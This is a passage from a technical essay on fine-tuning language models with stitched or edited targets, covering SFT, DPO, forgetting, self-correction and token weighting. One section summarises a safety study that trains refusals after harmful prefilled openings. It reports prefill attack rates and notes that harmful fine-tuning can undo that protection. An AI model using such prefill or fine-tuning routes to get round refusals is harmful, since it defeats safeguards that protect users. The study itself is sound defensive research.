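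Most of the improvement on open-ended prompts came from training on good answers, whether selected or fused. Selected answers raised the 111B model's win rate by 21.0 points, and fused answers added another 2.5. But when GPT-4o judged the two trained 111B models directly against each other, the one trained on selected answers won slightly more often in 9 of 11 languages, though Khairi and colleagues call the two mostly on par. At 7B, the model trained on selected answers won in every language. I would therefore treat fusion's advantage on open-ended prompts as unproven. Its gains in translation are small but more consistent.

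The gain after training was also much smaller than the improvement in the targets. In the geography training data, 58.6% of the fused answers were correct, compared with 49.8% of the selected ones, but the model trained on fused answers scored only 1.8 points higher than the one trained on selected answers. A policy learns facts, reasoning habits and style from its targets, and these models were tested on questions they had not trained on.

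Fusion's advantage over selection also depended on having different teachers. Answers fused from all five teachers beat Gemini 2.5 Flash in 65.4% of comparisons, and selected answers beat it in 61.0%. With five samples from DeepSeek-V3 alone, the figures were 59.0% and 58.9%. A developer who fuses only the policy's own samples, to stay close to the policy, may therefore lose most of the benefit. However, fusing five samples from one model did help at inference, so this may vary between models.

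### Measuring a join

None of these training results isolates the joins, because a fused answer differs from a selected one in content, style and length as well. A developer can examine a join directly by comparing how likely the policy finds a segment in its new place and in its old one. Let s be the segment, p the text before it in its own sample, and p′ the text before it in the constructed target. The change is

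J = log π(s | x, p′) − log π(s | x, p)

If J is −1, the segment is about 2.7 times less likely after its new prefix. The table shows J for five segments placed after Sample B's opening, "It was finished in 1889, in time for the World's Fair." The first two segments come from Sample A, and the others come from imagined further samples. The log-probabilities are invented to illustrate the pattern.

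| Segment | Old place | New place | J | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It is 330 metres tall." | −5 | −6 | −1 | none |
| "It was ten years late for its fair." | −14 | −27 | −13 | contradiction |
| "The second figure includes the antennas." | −12 | −20 | −8 | broken reference |
| "And it's a whopping 330 metres tall!" | −10 | −17 | −7 | shift of style |
| "It was finished in 1889." | −8 | −5 | +3 | repetition |

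"The second figure" originally followed a sentence with two heights, and now there are none for it to refer to. The cheerful version of the height is true and easy to understand but sounds like a different writer. J is low for both of these faults and for the contradiction, so it does not distinguish between them.

The measure can miss repetition entirely. Language models often assign high probability to copied text, especially after the first few repeated words, so J may even be positive. Searching for repeated phrases is a better test.

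A slightly negative J is normal. If the policy sampled s after p, the average value of J over many such segments is

E[J] = −KL( π(· | x, p) ‖ π(· | x, p′) )

A KL divergence is never negative, so this average is never above zero. Segments tend to score highest after the prefix they were originally written to follow. A developer could set the threshold by measuring J for prefix changes known to be harmless, such as a paraphrase. Checking J token by token also helps, because averaging over a long segment can hide a single contradictory word.

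J measures how well a join fits according to the policy, not whether the text is true. After Sample B's opening, the policy wrote that the tower was 230 metres tall. If it usually makes that mistake there, "330" will be unlikely and J will be strongly negative. A strict filter would then discard a correct target because the policy was wrong, which is when the correction is most useful. It makes more sense to use J to choose which joins to inspect than to reject targets automatically.

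Other tests look for contradictions in the text itself. To score research reports, Chen and colleagues split each report into claims, use a numerical measure of similarity to find pairs on related topics, and have a language model judge whether each pair is consistent. A contradictory pair counts five times as much as a consistent one. Filtering by similarity avoids many comparisons, but it relies on dissimilar claims being consistent. It could miss the conflict between "finished in 1889" and "ten years late for its fair", which have few words in common. Nearly every model's reports scored between 0.97 and 1.00, so ordinary model writing rarely contradicts itself by this measure. A clearly lower score for stitched text would suggest that the joins caused the contradictions.

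Checking whether the policy still reaches the right answer after a join can be a misleading test of that join. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) explains that if a model can answer from the question alone, its final answer may stay the same even when the reasoning before it has been corrupted. For example, a policy that knows the tower's height well might write 330 after almost any prefix.

### Training on disordered reasoning

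If incoherent targets do harm, the harm should be clearest when the targets are badly disordered. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) took 4,618 correct mathematics solutions from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview. Each contained long reasoning, with checks and changes of direction, followed by a clean solution. They used Llama 3.3 70B to divide the reasoning into steps, then shuffled some of the steps, deleted them, or replaced them with steps from other problems. They left the clean solution unchanged and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version with SFT.

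The scores below are averages over four mathematics tests. Without any training the model scored 54.2, and with intact solutions it scored 66.3.

| Change to the steps | 33% of steps | 67% of steps | 100% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 62.3 | 57.2 | 56.1 |
| Deleted | 62.3 | 53.5 | 49.5 |
| Replaced with steps from other problems | 63.7 | 52.0 | 44.5 |

Replacement is the closest of the three to careless stitching. Every inserted step made sense in the solution it came from, but training on the combined steps left the model worse than it was without training. When all the steps came from the right problem but were in random order, nearly all of the gain disappeared.

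The model also reproduced the training data's faults in its own writing. After training on shuffled steps, more than 92% of its responses began with words like "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. After training on replaced steps, it might announce a second case without having given a first. These broken references are the most direct evidence here that a policy learns bad joins along with the content around them.

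Errors inside the steps did much less damage. Training on solutions that ended in a wrong answer still produced a score of 63.1, and training on solutions with half of their digits replaced at random produced 64.2. The score fell to 2.7 only when every digit was random. Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of the reasoning matters more than the content of each step. *Language Models Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), the published version, reports in its abstract that disordered steps yield smaller improvements or even degrade performance, which fits the milder cases in the table.

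Other studies find that content matters more. In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026), making half of the training examples lead to wrong answers reduced accuracy by 12.0 points for one style of reasoning and 12.8 for another. *Shape of Thought* (2025) falls in between. When a quarter of the examples contained thoroughly flawed reasoning, accuracy was about 5 points lower than with a model's ordinary reasoning, and roughly the same as with correct solutions written by people. Before training, the model-written examples, flawed or not, were easier for the trained model to predict than the human-written ones, which may have offset some of the harm.

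Li and colleagues' model may have tolerated wrong digits because it already knew a good deal of mathematics. It scored 84.8% on one of the four tests before any training. A strong model may recognize a false sum as a slip and learn the approach without the error. That protection is much weaker for isolated facts. Nothing in the sentence "The Eiffel Tower was finished in 1899" reveals that the year is wrong, so a policy trained on it may learn the wrong year.

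The shuffling experiments are less informative about careful stitching. A careful stitcher takes segments that answer the same prompt, puts them in a sensible order and checks the joins, while Li and colleagues broke the order at random. Disturbing a third of the steps lowered scores by between 2.6 and 4.0 points, and differences of that size are hard to interpret. One of the four tests has only 30 problems, so a single problem changes its score by 3.3 points. We can't tell from these results whether one awkward join in a long solution does any harm. In a two-sentence answer, the same join would affect a much larger share of the text.

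*Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) separates two kinds of fault that stitching can produce. It trains models on reasoning with an error in the first or last equation, carried forward where necessary so that later steps agree with it. Some versions also swap the final answer, so that correct reasoning ends in a wrong answer or flawed reasoning ends in a correct one. The carried-forward error leaves the text wrong but coherent, while the swapped answer creates a join where the conclusion no longer follows from the reasoning. Varying the error type and the proportion of corrupted data brings the total to 361 trained models. According to its title, later reinforcement learning can undo such damage. If that also holds for stitched text, bad joins would matter less when the policy is later trained with reliable checks on its answers. Essays and advice have no such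 check, so the stitcher would have to get their joins right the first time.

A direct test of careful stitching would keep the facts and their order the same and vary only the joins. One policy could train on unedited stitched answers, and another on the same answers with references repaired and repetitions removed. Whole answers sampled from the policy, with the same facts, would serve as the baseline. The test could also measure how often each trained policy contradicts itself or refers to something it never mentioned, because scoring only the final answers could miss both errors.

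## Imitating text the model would not have written

A constructed target can be true and coherent and still be text that the policy would almost never write. Suppose an editor changes three tokens in a 100-token answer. The policy gives each of the 97 unchanged tokens a probability of 0.9 and each edited token a probability of 0.001. Measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, the SFT loss is

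97 × 0.105 + 3 × 6.908 ≈ 10.2 + 20.7 = 30.9

The edits are 3% of the text but supply two thirds of the loss.

The edited tokens supply less of the update, about a quarter. A model computes a score for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. If a target token has probability q, SFT pushes its score up in proportion to 1 − q. This is 0.1 for each of the 97 unchanged tokens and 0.999 for each of the 3 edited ones, so the edits supply 3.0 of a total of 12.7.

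However, the pushes from sampled tokens tend to cancel out over many samples. When the policy draws its favourite token, 90% of the time, training raises that token's score by 0.1. The other 10% of the time it draws something else, and the favourite's score falls by 0.9. The average is zero, and the same holds for any set of probabilities:

Σᵥ π(v) ∇ log π(v) = ∇ Σᵥ π(v) = 0

The policy did not sample the editor's tokens, so nothing cancels their effect on training. If the same kind of edit recurs throughout a dataset, it largely determines what the policy learns. This is useful when the edits correct dates, but less useful when an editor habitually changes "big" to "substantial".

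Training on correct but unfamiliar text can make a policy worse at the task it is being trained on. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), Qwen3-4B solved 92.5% of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test. Fine-tuning on the dataset's own solutions lowered this to 83.1%, while fine-tuning on correct solutions sampled from the model raised it to 94.6%. The two sets of solutions probably also differ in length and detail, so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole gap. But in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025) also found that training on whichever available answer the policy assigned the highest probability worked better than training on the strongest model's answers.

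### Errors that compound

SFT trains the policy to continue the target's text, but when the policy answers a user, it has to continue its own. If it still writes 1899, it has to continue from text that never appeared in the corrected answers.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) addresses this problem for learners that imitate an expert. Suppose a task takes T steps, and the learner makes a mistake with probability ε at each step as long as its situation resembles the training data. In the worst case, every step after the first mistake is also wrong. A first mistake at step t has a probability of at most ε and leads to at most T − t + 1 wrong steps, so the expected number of wrong steps is at most

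ε (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε T(T + 1) / 2

With 200 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, this comes to about 20 wrong steps, compared with an expected 0.2 if mistakes did not spread.

The paper's remedy is an algorithm called DAgger. The learner acts, the expert says what it would have done in each situation the learner reached, and these answers are added to the training data for the next round. Because the learner trains on situations it reaches itself, its mistakes grow in proportion to T instead of T². *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) gives guarantees for a version of DAgger that uses the logarithmic loss, as SFT does.

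The worst case is too pessimistic for most text. Suppose the policy recovers from a mistake with probability r at each step. Each mistake then leads to about 1/r wrong steps, for a total of about εT/r. If r is 0.2, the example above has one wrong step instead of 20. Ordinary text is full of corrections, so language models have presumably learned something about recovering from mistakes. Errors also have little room to spread in a short answer about the Eiffel Tower, whereas a programming agent may take hundreds of actions that depend on each other.

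Researchers have therefore applied DAgger's idea to agents. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025), the policy begins a software task and an expert model takes over partway through. The policy then trains with SFT on the attempts that pass unit tests. These attempts combine text from two models, but the expert wrote its part to follow the policy's, so the two should fit together. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) alternates between policy and teacher within an attempt. Its 4- and 8-billion-parameter agents beat agents trained with ordinary SFT and agents trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each sampled answer relative to others for the same prompt. The paper attributes the gains partly to better recovery from errors.

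One difficulty is that DAgger relies on the expert at every step. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) points out that an agent's action often proves right or wrong only later, when a tool returns a result or the whole task fails. The expert can also be wrong. The expert's continuation therefore needs its own check, such as the unit tests above.

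### Facts the policy does not know

An edit can also introduce a fact that the policy doesn't know. In 2023, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that this encourages hallucination. For example, training on a response that says the Eiffel Tower was finished in 1889 encourages the policy to report what it knows if it already knows the date, but otherwise trains it to state a year without knowing one. The editor usually can't tell whether the policy knows the fact.

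Two 2024 experiments summarized in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) fit this argument. Gekhman and colleagues found that models hallucinated more as the share of new facts in their fine-tuning data rose. Kang and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model, when asked a question it couldn't answer, imitated the training responses to other questions it had been unable to answer.

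In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Gekhman's experiment to find the cause. They put each question to Qwen 2.5 1.5B 20 times, varying the examples in the prompt. A fact counted as known if the model was always right and as unknown if it never was. They then trained the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and tested it on other known facts. Accuracy on these rose to 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell to 78% as it learned the unknown facts. When the training data contained only known facts, accuracy ended at 96%.

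Schulman's argument could explain this fall, since half of the examples rewarded the model for answering questions it had no answer to. Another explanation is that new facts overwrite similar old ones. Kaplan and colleagues tested the two explanations by inventing places and assigning them to countries. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers. The model knew neither kind, so if training it to answer without knowledge caused the errors, both kinds should have lowered accuracy equally. After a million new facts, the realistic names had lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, and the random identifiers by 4 at most.

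With 10,000 facts, the drop rose from 2.1 points for random identifiers to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points as the names became more like real ones. Kaplan and colleagues describe a kind of memory in which learning that Bergadena is in Greece also makes the model more likely to place Milan in Greece, in proportion to how similarly it represents the two names. By that logic, correcting the date a model gives for one monument could also alter the dates it gives for similar monuments.

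This is good evidence that interference causes the loss of known facts, but it leaves Schulman's main worry open because all of these tests concern facts the model used to know. A policy that had learned to bluff about things it never knew could still pass them. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) comes closer to testing for bluffing because it measures overconfidence in inaccurate predictions, which appeared at the same time as the models learned facts about the people in their training data. Fine-tuning on new people also quickly lowered performance on earlier ones, and mixing the old facts back in helped only partly.

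A newly learned fact may also be of limited use. *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 2 on questions and answers containing new information and found that the model could not reason reliably about it. A policy that has learned to write that the Eiffel Tower was finished in 1889 might still say that it was finished too late for that year's World's Fair.

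The damage is smaller in ordinary instruction data, where new facts are less concentrated. When Kaplan and colleagues trained the same model on 15,000 general instruction examples, its accuracy on known facts was only 2.6 points lower after training than before. Training on corrections can also reduce hallucination. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), SFT on examples of a model correcting or retracting false claims gave results 8 percentage points better than the untrained model's in one setting, but more than 15 points worse than reinforcement learning. That comparison used a single training run and far less data for SFT than for reinforcement learning.

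Training only part of the network may help if a developer wants the model to learn the style of the edited answers but not their facts. Kaplan and colleagues updated only the attention layers, which carry information between tokens. The model still learned the question format, but it learned only 1% of the new facts and kept 93% accuracy on the known ones. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* reports that adding a small number of known facts late in training also reduces hallucination.

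A developer can estimate whether a correction is new to the policy by sampling several answers to the question, as Kaplan and colleagues did. If 1889 appears in some of the answers, the correction probably strengthens a fact the policy has partly learned, though a single appearance is weak evidence because it could be a lucky guess. If 1889 never appears, the correction probably introduces a new fact. Stitching is less likely than editing to do this, because every claim in a stitched target comes from one of the policy's own samples.

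### Forgetting other skills

The loss of known facts is a special case of forgetting, in which training on one task damages performance on others. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with SFT and with reinforcement learning. They tried many settings of each method to compare models with similar scores on the new task. Reinforcement learning left scores on unrelated tests nearly unchanged, while SFT lowered them, most sharply after training on mathematics.

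The best predictor of forgetting was how far the trained policy had moved from the starting model on prompts from the new task:

Eₓ[ KL( π₀(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) ) ]

A curve based on this distance explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among language models. In a small experiment with images it explained 96%, while the best measure of how much the network's weights had changed explained 58%.

Reinforcement learning moves the policy less because it reweights answers that the policy already gives. Suppose the policy is right a quarter of the time, and training keeps only its right answers, in their existing proportions. The new distribution is log 4, or about 1.4 nats, from the old one, and Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no other distribution that is always right is closer. By the same measure, a policy that always gave the edited answer from the start of this section would be 30.9 nats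 away. (Both distances run from the new distribution to the old one, the opposite direction to the formula above. In the image experiment, this direction predicted forgetting almost as well.)

SFT can also preserve old skills if its targets are close enough to the policy. In the image experiment, a small network classified digits as odd or even, and any label with the right parity counted as correct. Shenfeld and colleagues could therefore identify the correct labels closest to the network's existing behaviour. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

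Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison in *Retaining by Doing*, using correct answers from the larger Llama 3.3 70B as SFT targets and GRPO for reinforcement learning. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the task each model was trained on and on other tasks.

| Training task | Method | Llama 3.1 8B: task | Llama: other tasks | Qwen 2.5 7B: task | Qwen: other tasks |
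|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | SFT | +25.2 | −27.8 | +24.2 | −5.6 |
| Following instructions | GRPO | +18.4 | −3.4 | +17.0 | −0.2 |
| General knowledge | SFT | +11.1 | −38.5 | +9.4 | −14.6 |
| General knowledge | GRPO | +14.6 | +0.2 | +8.4 | −0.2 |
| Number puzzles | SFT | +25.5 | −36.4 | +10.4 | −29.2 |
| Number puzzles | GRPO | +60.4 | +0.5 | +29.2 | +0.3 |

The training settings may account for part of these severe drops. In a separate test, SFT with a tenth of the learning rate caused less forgetting, but the model learned less of the new task, even with more training.

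Chen and colleagues also tried SFT on the policy's own correct answers. Forgetting was still severe when they sampled all the answers from the starting model, but mild or absent when they sampled new answers from the current policy at the start of each pass through the data. With the resampled answers, accuracy on the new task matched or exceeded that of ordinary SFT. Edited targets consist mostly of text sampled from an earlier version of the policy, so training on them may still cause forgetting once the policy has changed. A developer could sample and edit new answers after each pass, which is feasible if a model does the editing but expensive if people do.

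Chen and colleagues found that distance did not always predict forgetting in their experiments, so how well it does is still in dispute. Both studies compared only answers that differed from the policy's own throughout, so the amount of forgetting caused by lightly edited answers is unknown.

### Why training on corrections did not teach self-correction

A developer who has collected drafts and corrections may want the policy to learn to correct drafts as well as to produce the corrected answer. The policy would then be trained to write the better version after seeing the faulty draft. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition mathematics. The model answered a problem, was told there might be an error, and answered again.

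Kumar and colleagues built two kinds of training data. For the first, they kept cases where the model had corrected its own wrong answer. For the second, they made stitched targets by joining a wrong answer from one sample to a right answer from another. They also tried versions of each dataset with added examples in which both answers were right, to discourage needless changes.

| Training data | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
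|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Real corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Real corrections, plus right pairs | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Stitched corrections | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Stitched corrections, plus right pairs | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

Training on stitched corrections mainly stopped the model from changing right answers to wrong ones. The model fixed only slightly more wrong answers than before. With pairs of right answers added to the training data, its second answer was never better or worse than its first.

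Kumar and colleagues identify two causes. First, the errors in the data came from the starting model, so as training went on, the policy got better at fixing those errors but worse at fixing its own, which had changed. Second, the policy could do well in training by giving its best answer first and then repeating it. Sampling new responses from the current policy solves only the first problem, and ordinary reinforcement learning also produced a policy that rarely changed its answer.

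The SCoRe method therefore has two stages of reinforcement learning. The first stage trains the model's second answer while keeping its first answer close to the starting model's. The second stage rewards both answers, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one and a penalty for the reverse. The resulting model was right 60.0% of the time on its first attempt and 64.4% after correcting itself.

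*The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) describes a later experiment by Kang and colleagues that supports the same conclusion. They varied the proportion of SFT examples in which a wrong answer is followed by a right one. Llama 3.1 8B went from a wrong answer to a right one 5.0% of the time when trained on no such examples and 5.3% when trained only on them. Accuracy was about 4 points higher after training on the data with the most reflection than on the data with the least, but nearly all of that gain came from better first answers.

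SFT has worked better when the model is told whether its first attempt was wrong. In *Self-Distillation Zero* (He, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), a model attempts a problem, software checks the answer, and the model then gets a one-sentence instruction to rephrase the solution if it was right or start over if it was wrong. Training on 6,000 successful revisions raised average scores on mathematics and programming by 7.8 points for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 9.2 for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. SFT on 15,000 demonstrations from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 raised them by only 0.2 and 1.3 points.

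The trained models improved in the main tests without receiving a verdict on their answers. But their responses became very long and included many more revisions, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts. In a separate test that provided a verdict, revising raised the Qwen model's accuracy by 1.1 points before training and 5.0 points after.

In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), fine-tuning on examples of errors and corrections reduced models' failure to correct errors in their own output by 76%. The improvement carried over to mathematics, although almost none of the examples were mathematical. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, fine-tuning on stitched corrections raised the share of another model's faulty programs that the policy could repair from 47.3% to 59.8%, nearly as high as SCoRe's 60.6%. But when the same policy revised its own programs,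 its second attempts were worse than its first. SFT seems to teach a policy to repair a given error more reliably than to find its own, which may help explain why results differ so much.

The content of the targets also matters. In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026), SFT on demonstrations lengthened a model's reasoning but made it backtrack less. Reinforcement learning left the overall amount of backtracking about the same and shifted it towards problems the model could solve. But reinforcement learning depends on the model already having some ability. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that models that could not yet reason well in Korean did not learn to self-correct in Korean through reinforcement learning.

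### Bad openings followed by a recovery

The unlikely text discussed so far has been an unwanted side effect of improving a target. Developers can also create unlikely text on purpose, to teach the policy what to do after it has made a mistake. This raises r, the chance of recovering in the calculation above.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) applies this idea to refusals. A model usually learns to refuse harmful requests from examples that refuse from the first word. According to the paper, such training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. If an answer begins by complying, the model has had little training in how to stop.

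The remedy is to combine a harmful request x with the first k tokens of a harmful answer h, followed by a refusal r. Half of the time k is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. The loss for each example is

L = −log π(r | x, h₁ … hₖ)

The join is terrible by the standards of the previous section, because the answer may break off mid-sentence and be followed by a refusal. The paper acknowledges that the text isn't coherent and notes that neither human writers nor sampling would be likely to produce it, so someone has to construct it.

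The training set had only 256 such examples. To preserve the other behaviour of the model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, the researchers mixed in harmless instructions paired with the model's original answers. They then tested the model by starting its answers with part of a harmful response. Training reduced the share of harmful answers from 42.1% to 2.8% when this opening was five tokens long, and from 57.0% to 4.5% when it was 40 tokens long. The model's win rate on ordinary instructions fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. Fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo the protection.

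The bad opening appears in the text but not in the loss. The reason is clear from the log-probability of the whole example, with b for the bad opening and r for the recovery:

log π(b, r | x) = log π(b | x) + log π(r | x, b)

Ordinary SFT would raise both terms and so make the model more likely to start badly. Leaving out the first term trains only the recovery. For the Eiffel Tower, the context might be "The Eiffel Tower was finished in 1899" and the target "Actually, that is wrong. It was finished in 1889." If the loss covered the whole passage, the policy might learn to give the wrong date first and then correct it.

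Including an error in the loss is less harmful if the policy sampled it, because the gradients from a policy's own samples tend to cancel. This may be why *Self-Distillation Zero* succeeded even though one of its two losses covers the whole sequence, including a possibly wrong first attempt. But the gradients don't fully cancel if the developer selects attempts because they are wrong.

The same principle works with preference training. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) gives the policy a partial solution whose last step is wrong and trains it to prefer a next step that corrects the error over one that builds on it. The wrong step is part of the context for both continuations, so the loss never rewards writing it.

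Readers would rather get the right answer at once than a wrong one followed by a correction, so recovery examples are most useful for hidden reasoning, for long tasks, and where continuing would be dangerous. For the dangerous cases, *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) describes an alternative in which the model can produce a special token to discard everything it has written so far and start again.

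### Giving less weight to unlikely tokens

Another way to limit the damage is to change how much each token counts. *InfoSFT* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) explains the problem by comparing SFT with reinforcement learning. If the model gives the target probability q, the SFT update is the same, on average, as a reinforcement learning update in which the target gets a reward of 1/q and every other output gets zero. A token with probability 0.9 thus gets a reward of about 1.1, and one with probability 0.001 gets 1,000.

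A 2025 method called DFT sets the reward to 1 regardless of probability, which amounts to multiplying each token's loss by q. InfoSFT uses the weight

w(q) = q · max(0, log [0.93 / 0.07] − log [q / (1 − q)])

Here 0.93 is roughly the average probability that models give to the tokens of their own correct answers. This weight is largest for tokens of middling probability. It falls to zero for tokens that the model already predicts with confidence, and it is very small for extremely unlikely ones. Applied to the 100-token answer with three edits, the methods give these weights:

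| Method | Weight at q = 0.9 | Weight at q = 0.3 | Weight at q = 0.001 | Edits' share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1 | 1 | 1 | 67% |
| DFT | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.001 | 0.2% |
| InfoSFT | 0.35 | 1.03 | 0.0095 | 5% |

A low probability for the correct token can mean that the policy is uncertain or that it strongly favors another token. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these cases using entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. If the policy gives 20 years equal probability for the tower's completion, the entropy is high, and the method gives the correct year full weight. If it gives 1899 a probability of 0.99 and ten other years 0.001 each, the entropy is low, and the weight falls to about 0.03. Diao and colleagues call the second case a confident conflict.

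They first tested whether such conflicts cause forgetting by ignoring tokens in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy. This almost eliminated forgetting on their tests. The result supports the hypothesis in *MixSD* (2026) that likely tokens need only small changes to the model, while unlikely ones push it in directions that disrupt its earlier behaviour.

The full method reduced forgetting more in some models than in others. After training on mathematics, Qwen3-4B-Instruct lost 4.6 points on general tests with SFT and 1.0 with entropy weighting, while its mathematics scores were nearly the same (69.4 and 69.3). GLM4-9B lost 6.0 points with SFT and still lost 3.9 with entropy weighting. DFT also reduced forgetting in Qwen3-4B, but the model then scored 63.5 on mathematics, down from 68.3 before training.

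Sabbaghi and colleagues found that their weighting could also improve learning. After training on mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 66.2% of the problems in one test with InfoSFT, compared with 61.6% with SFT and 59.2% with DFT. But SFT did better when the targets required something very unfamiliar, in this case a new format that separates reasoning from the answer. On another test, two passes of SFT raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 43.7% to 52.4%, while InfoSFT reached 47.5% and DFT fell to 38.1%. The weighted methods had given little weight to the tokens that introduced the format. One pass of SFT and then one of InfoSFT gave the best results on the hardest problems, though SFT alone still scored higher on this test.

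The same thing could happen to corrections. When an editor changes 1899 to 1889 because the policy is confidently wrong, the correction is a token that these methods suppress. They use only the policy's probabilities, which can be just as low for a needless change of style. None of these experiments used edited targets, for which the developer also has a record of what the editor changed and perhaps why. It would make sense to keep full weight on corrections that someone has checked and reduce it for other unlikely tokens.

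## What DPO learns from two nearly identical responses

An editor's correction and the original draft make a natural preference pair, with the correction as the chosen response. SFT would train the policy on the whole correction, including the words the editor left alone. DPO trains on the difference between the two responses, so the unchanged text before the edit has no effect on training, though the unchanged text after it does.

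### Before, at and after the edit

Suppose a draft reads "The Eiffel Tower was finished in 1899. It is 330 metres tall", and an editor changes only the year. Call the shared opening a, the shared ending c, and the two years e⁺ (1889) and e⁻ (1899). The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the difference between the two responses splits into three parts:

log π(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁻ | x) =

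[log π(a | x) − log π(a | x)]

\+ [log π(e⁺ | x, a) − log π(e⁻ | x, a)]

\+ [log π(c | x, a, e⁺) − log π(c | x, a, e⁻)]

The opening has the same context in both responses, so its log-probabilities cancel exactly in the margin, under both the policy and the reference model. DPO therefore does not train on the opening. This is useful if the editor missed an error there, because SFT would teach that error. The opening's probability can still drift, because training on the rest of the pair changes parameters that also affect it.

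At the year, DPO pushes the two alternatives apart. Raising log π(1889) on its own would raise the score for 1889 and lower every token's score in proportion to its probability. Lowering log π(1899) lowers the score for 1899 and raises every score in the same proportion. The proportional parts cancel, which leaves +1 for 1889, −1 for 1899 and nothing for any other token. If the policy gives 1889 a probability of 10%, 1899 70% and all other years 20%, a step of that size changes these to about 37%, 35% and 27%. (This treats each year as one token. If the tokenizer splits years into digits, the responses differ in the third digit, and the final 9 already belongs to the ending.)

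Both responses end with the same words, but those words follow different years, so their terms in the DPO loss do not cancel. DPO makes "It is 330 metres tall" more likely after 1889 and less likely after 1899, even though the height is correct in both. Any harm comes mostly from updates in one context affecting the other. The two contexts differ by a single token, and when a network represents two contexts similarly, much of an update in one carries over to the other.

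The table shows one token of the ending, with invented probabilities. A token with probability q gets a push of 1 − q, as in SFT, and 80% of each push carries over to the other context.

| Stage | Probability after 1889 | Probability after 1899 | Push up after 1889 | Push down after 1899 | Net push after 1889 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | +0.42 |
| Later | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.46 |

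At the start, the ending is more likely after 1899, because that is where the policy wrote it. The upward push is stronger than the downward push, so the token's probability rises. Once the ending has become likely after 1889 and unlikely after 1899, the downward push becomes stronger and starts to lower the token's probability in the corrected answer as well.

A similar rule holds for whole responses. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, work out how a small DPO step on one pair changes the chosen response. If g⁺ and g⁻ are the gradients of the two log-probabilities, the change in log π(y⁺ | x) is proportional to

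‖g⁺‖² − g⁺ · g⁻

The chosen response becomes less likely when the second term is larger than the first. This requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and g⁻ to be longer. Similarity between the responses therefore creates the risk but isn't enough on its own, since two identical responses have the same gradient and DPO learns nothing from them.

### How the loss hides the fall

Likelihood displacement is easy to miss in an edited pair because neither the loss nor the margin reveals it. Suppose both responses start with a log-probability of −10, and training lowers the correction to −12 and the draft to −16. The margin is then 4, so with β at 0.1 the loss falls from 0.693 to about 0.513. Both values would be the same if training had raised the correction to −6 and left the draft at −10.

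The margin also doesn't show whether the policy prefers the correction to the draft. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that DPO rewards improvement over the reference model, so the loss can fall while the policy still favours the rejected response. Suppose the reference model gives the correction a log-probability of −15 and the draft −10, and training moves them to −14 and −12. The margin is now 3 and the loss has fallen to 0.55, but the draft is still about seven times more likely. Edited pairs are prone to this because the policy wrote the draft and might never have written the correction.

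### Which pairs are at risk

Pal and colleagues, in a 2024 paper known as *Smaug*, suggested that pairs with a small edit distance cause likelihood displacement, and showed in controlled settings that they can. Razin and colleagues agree that similarity is the problem but measure it inside the model. They add up the model's hidden representations (the vectors from which it computes its next-token scores) over all positions in each response. With H⁺ and H⁻ for the two sums, their score is

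CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

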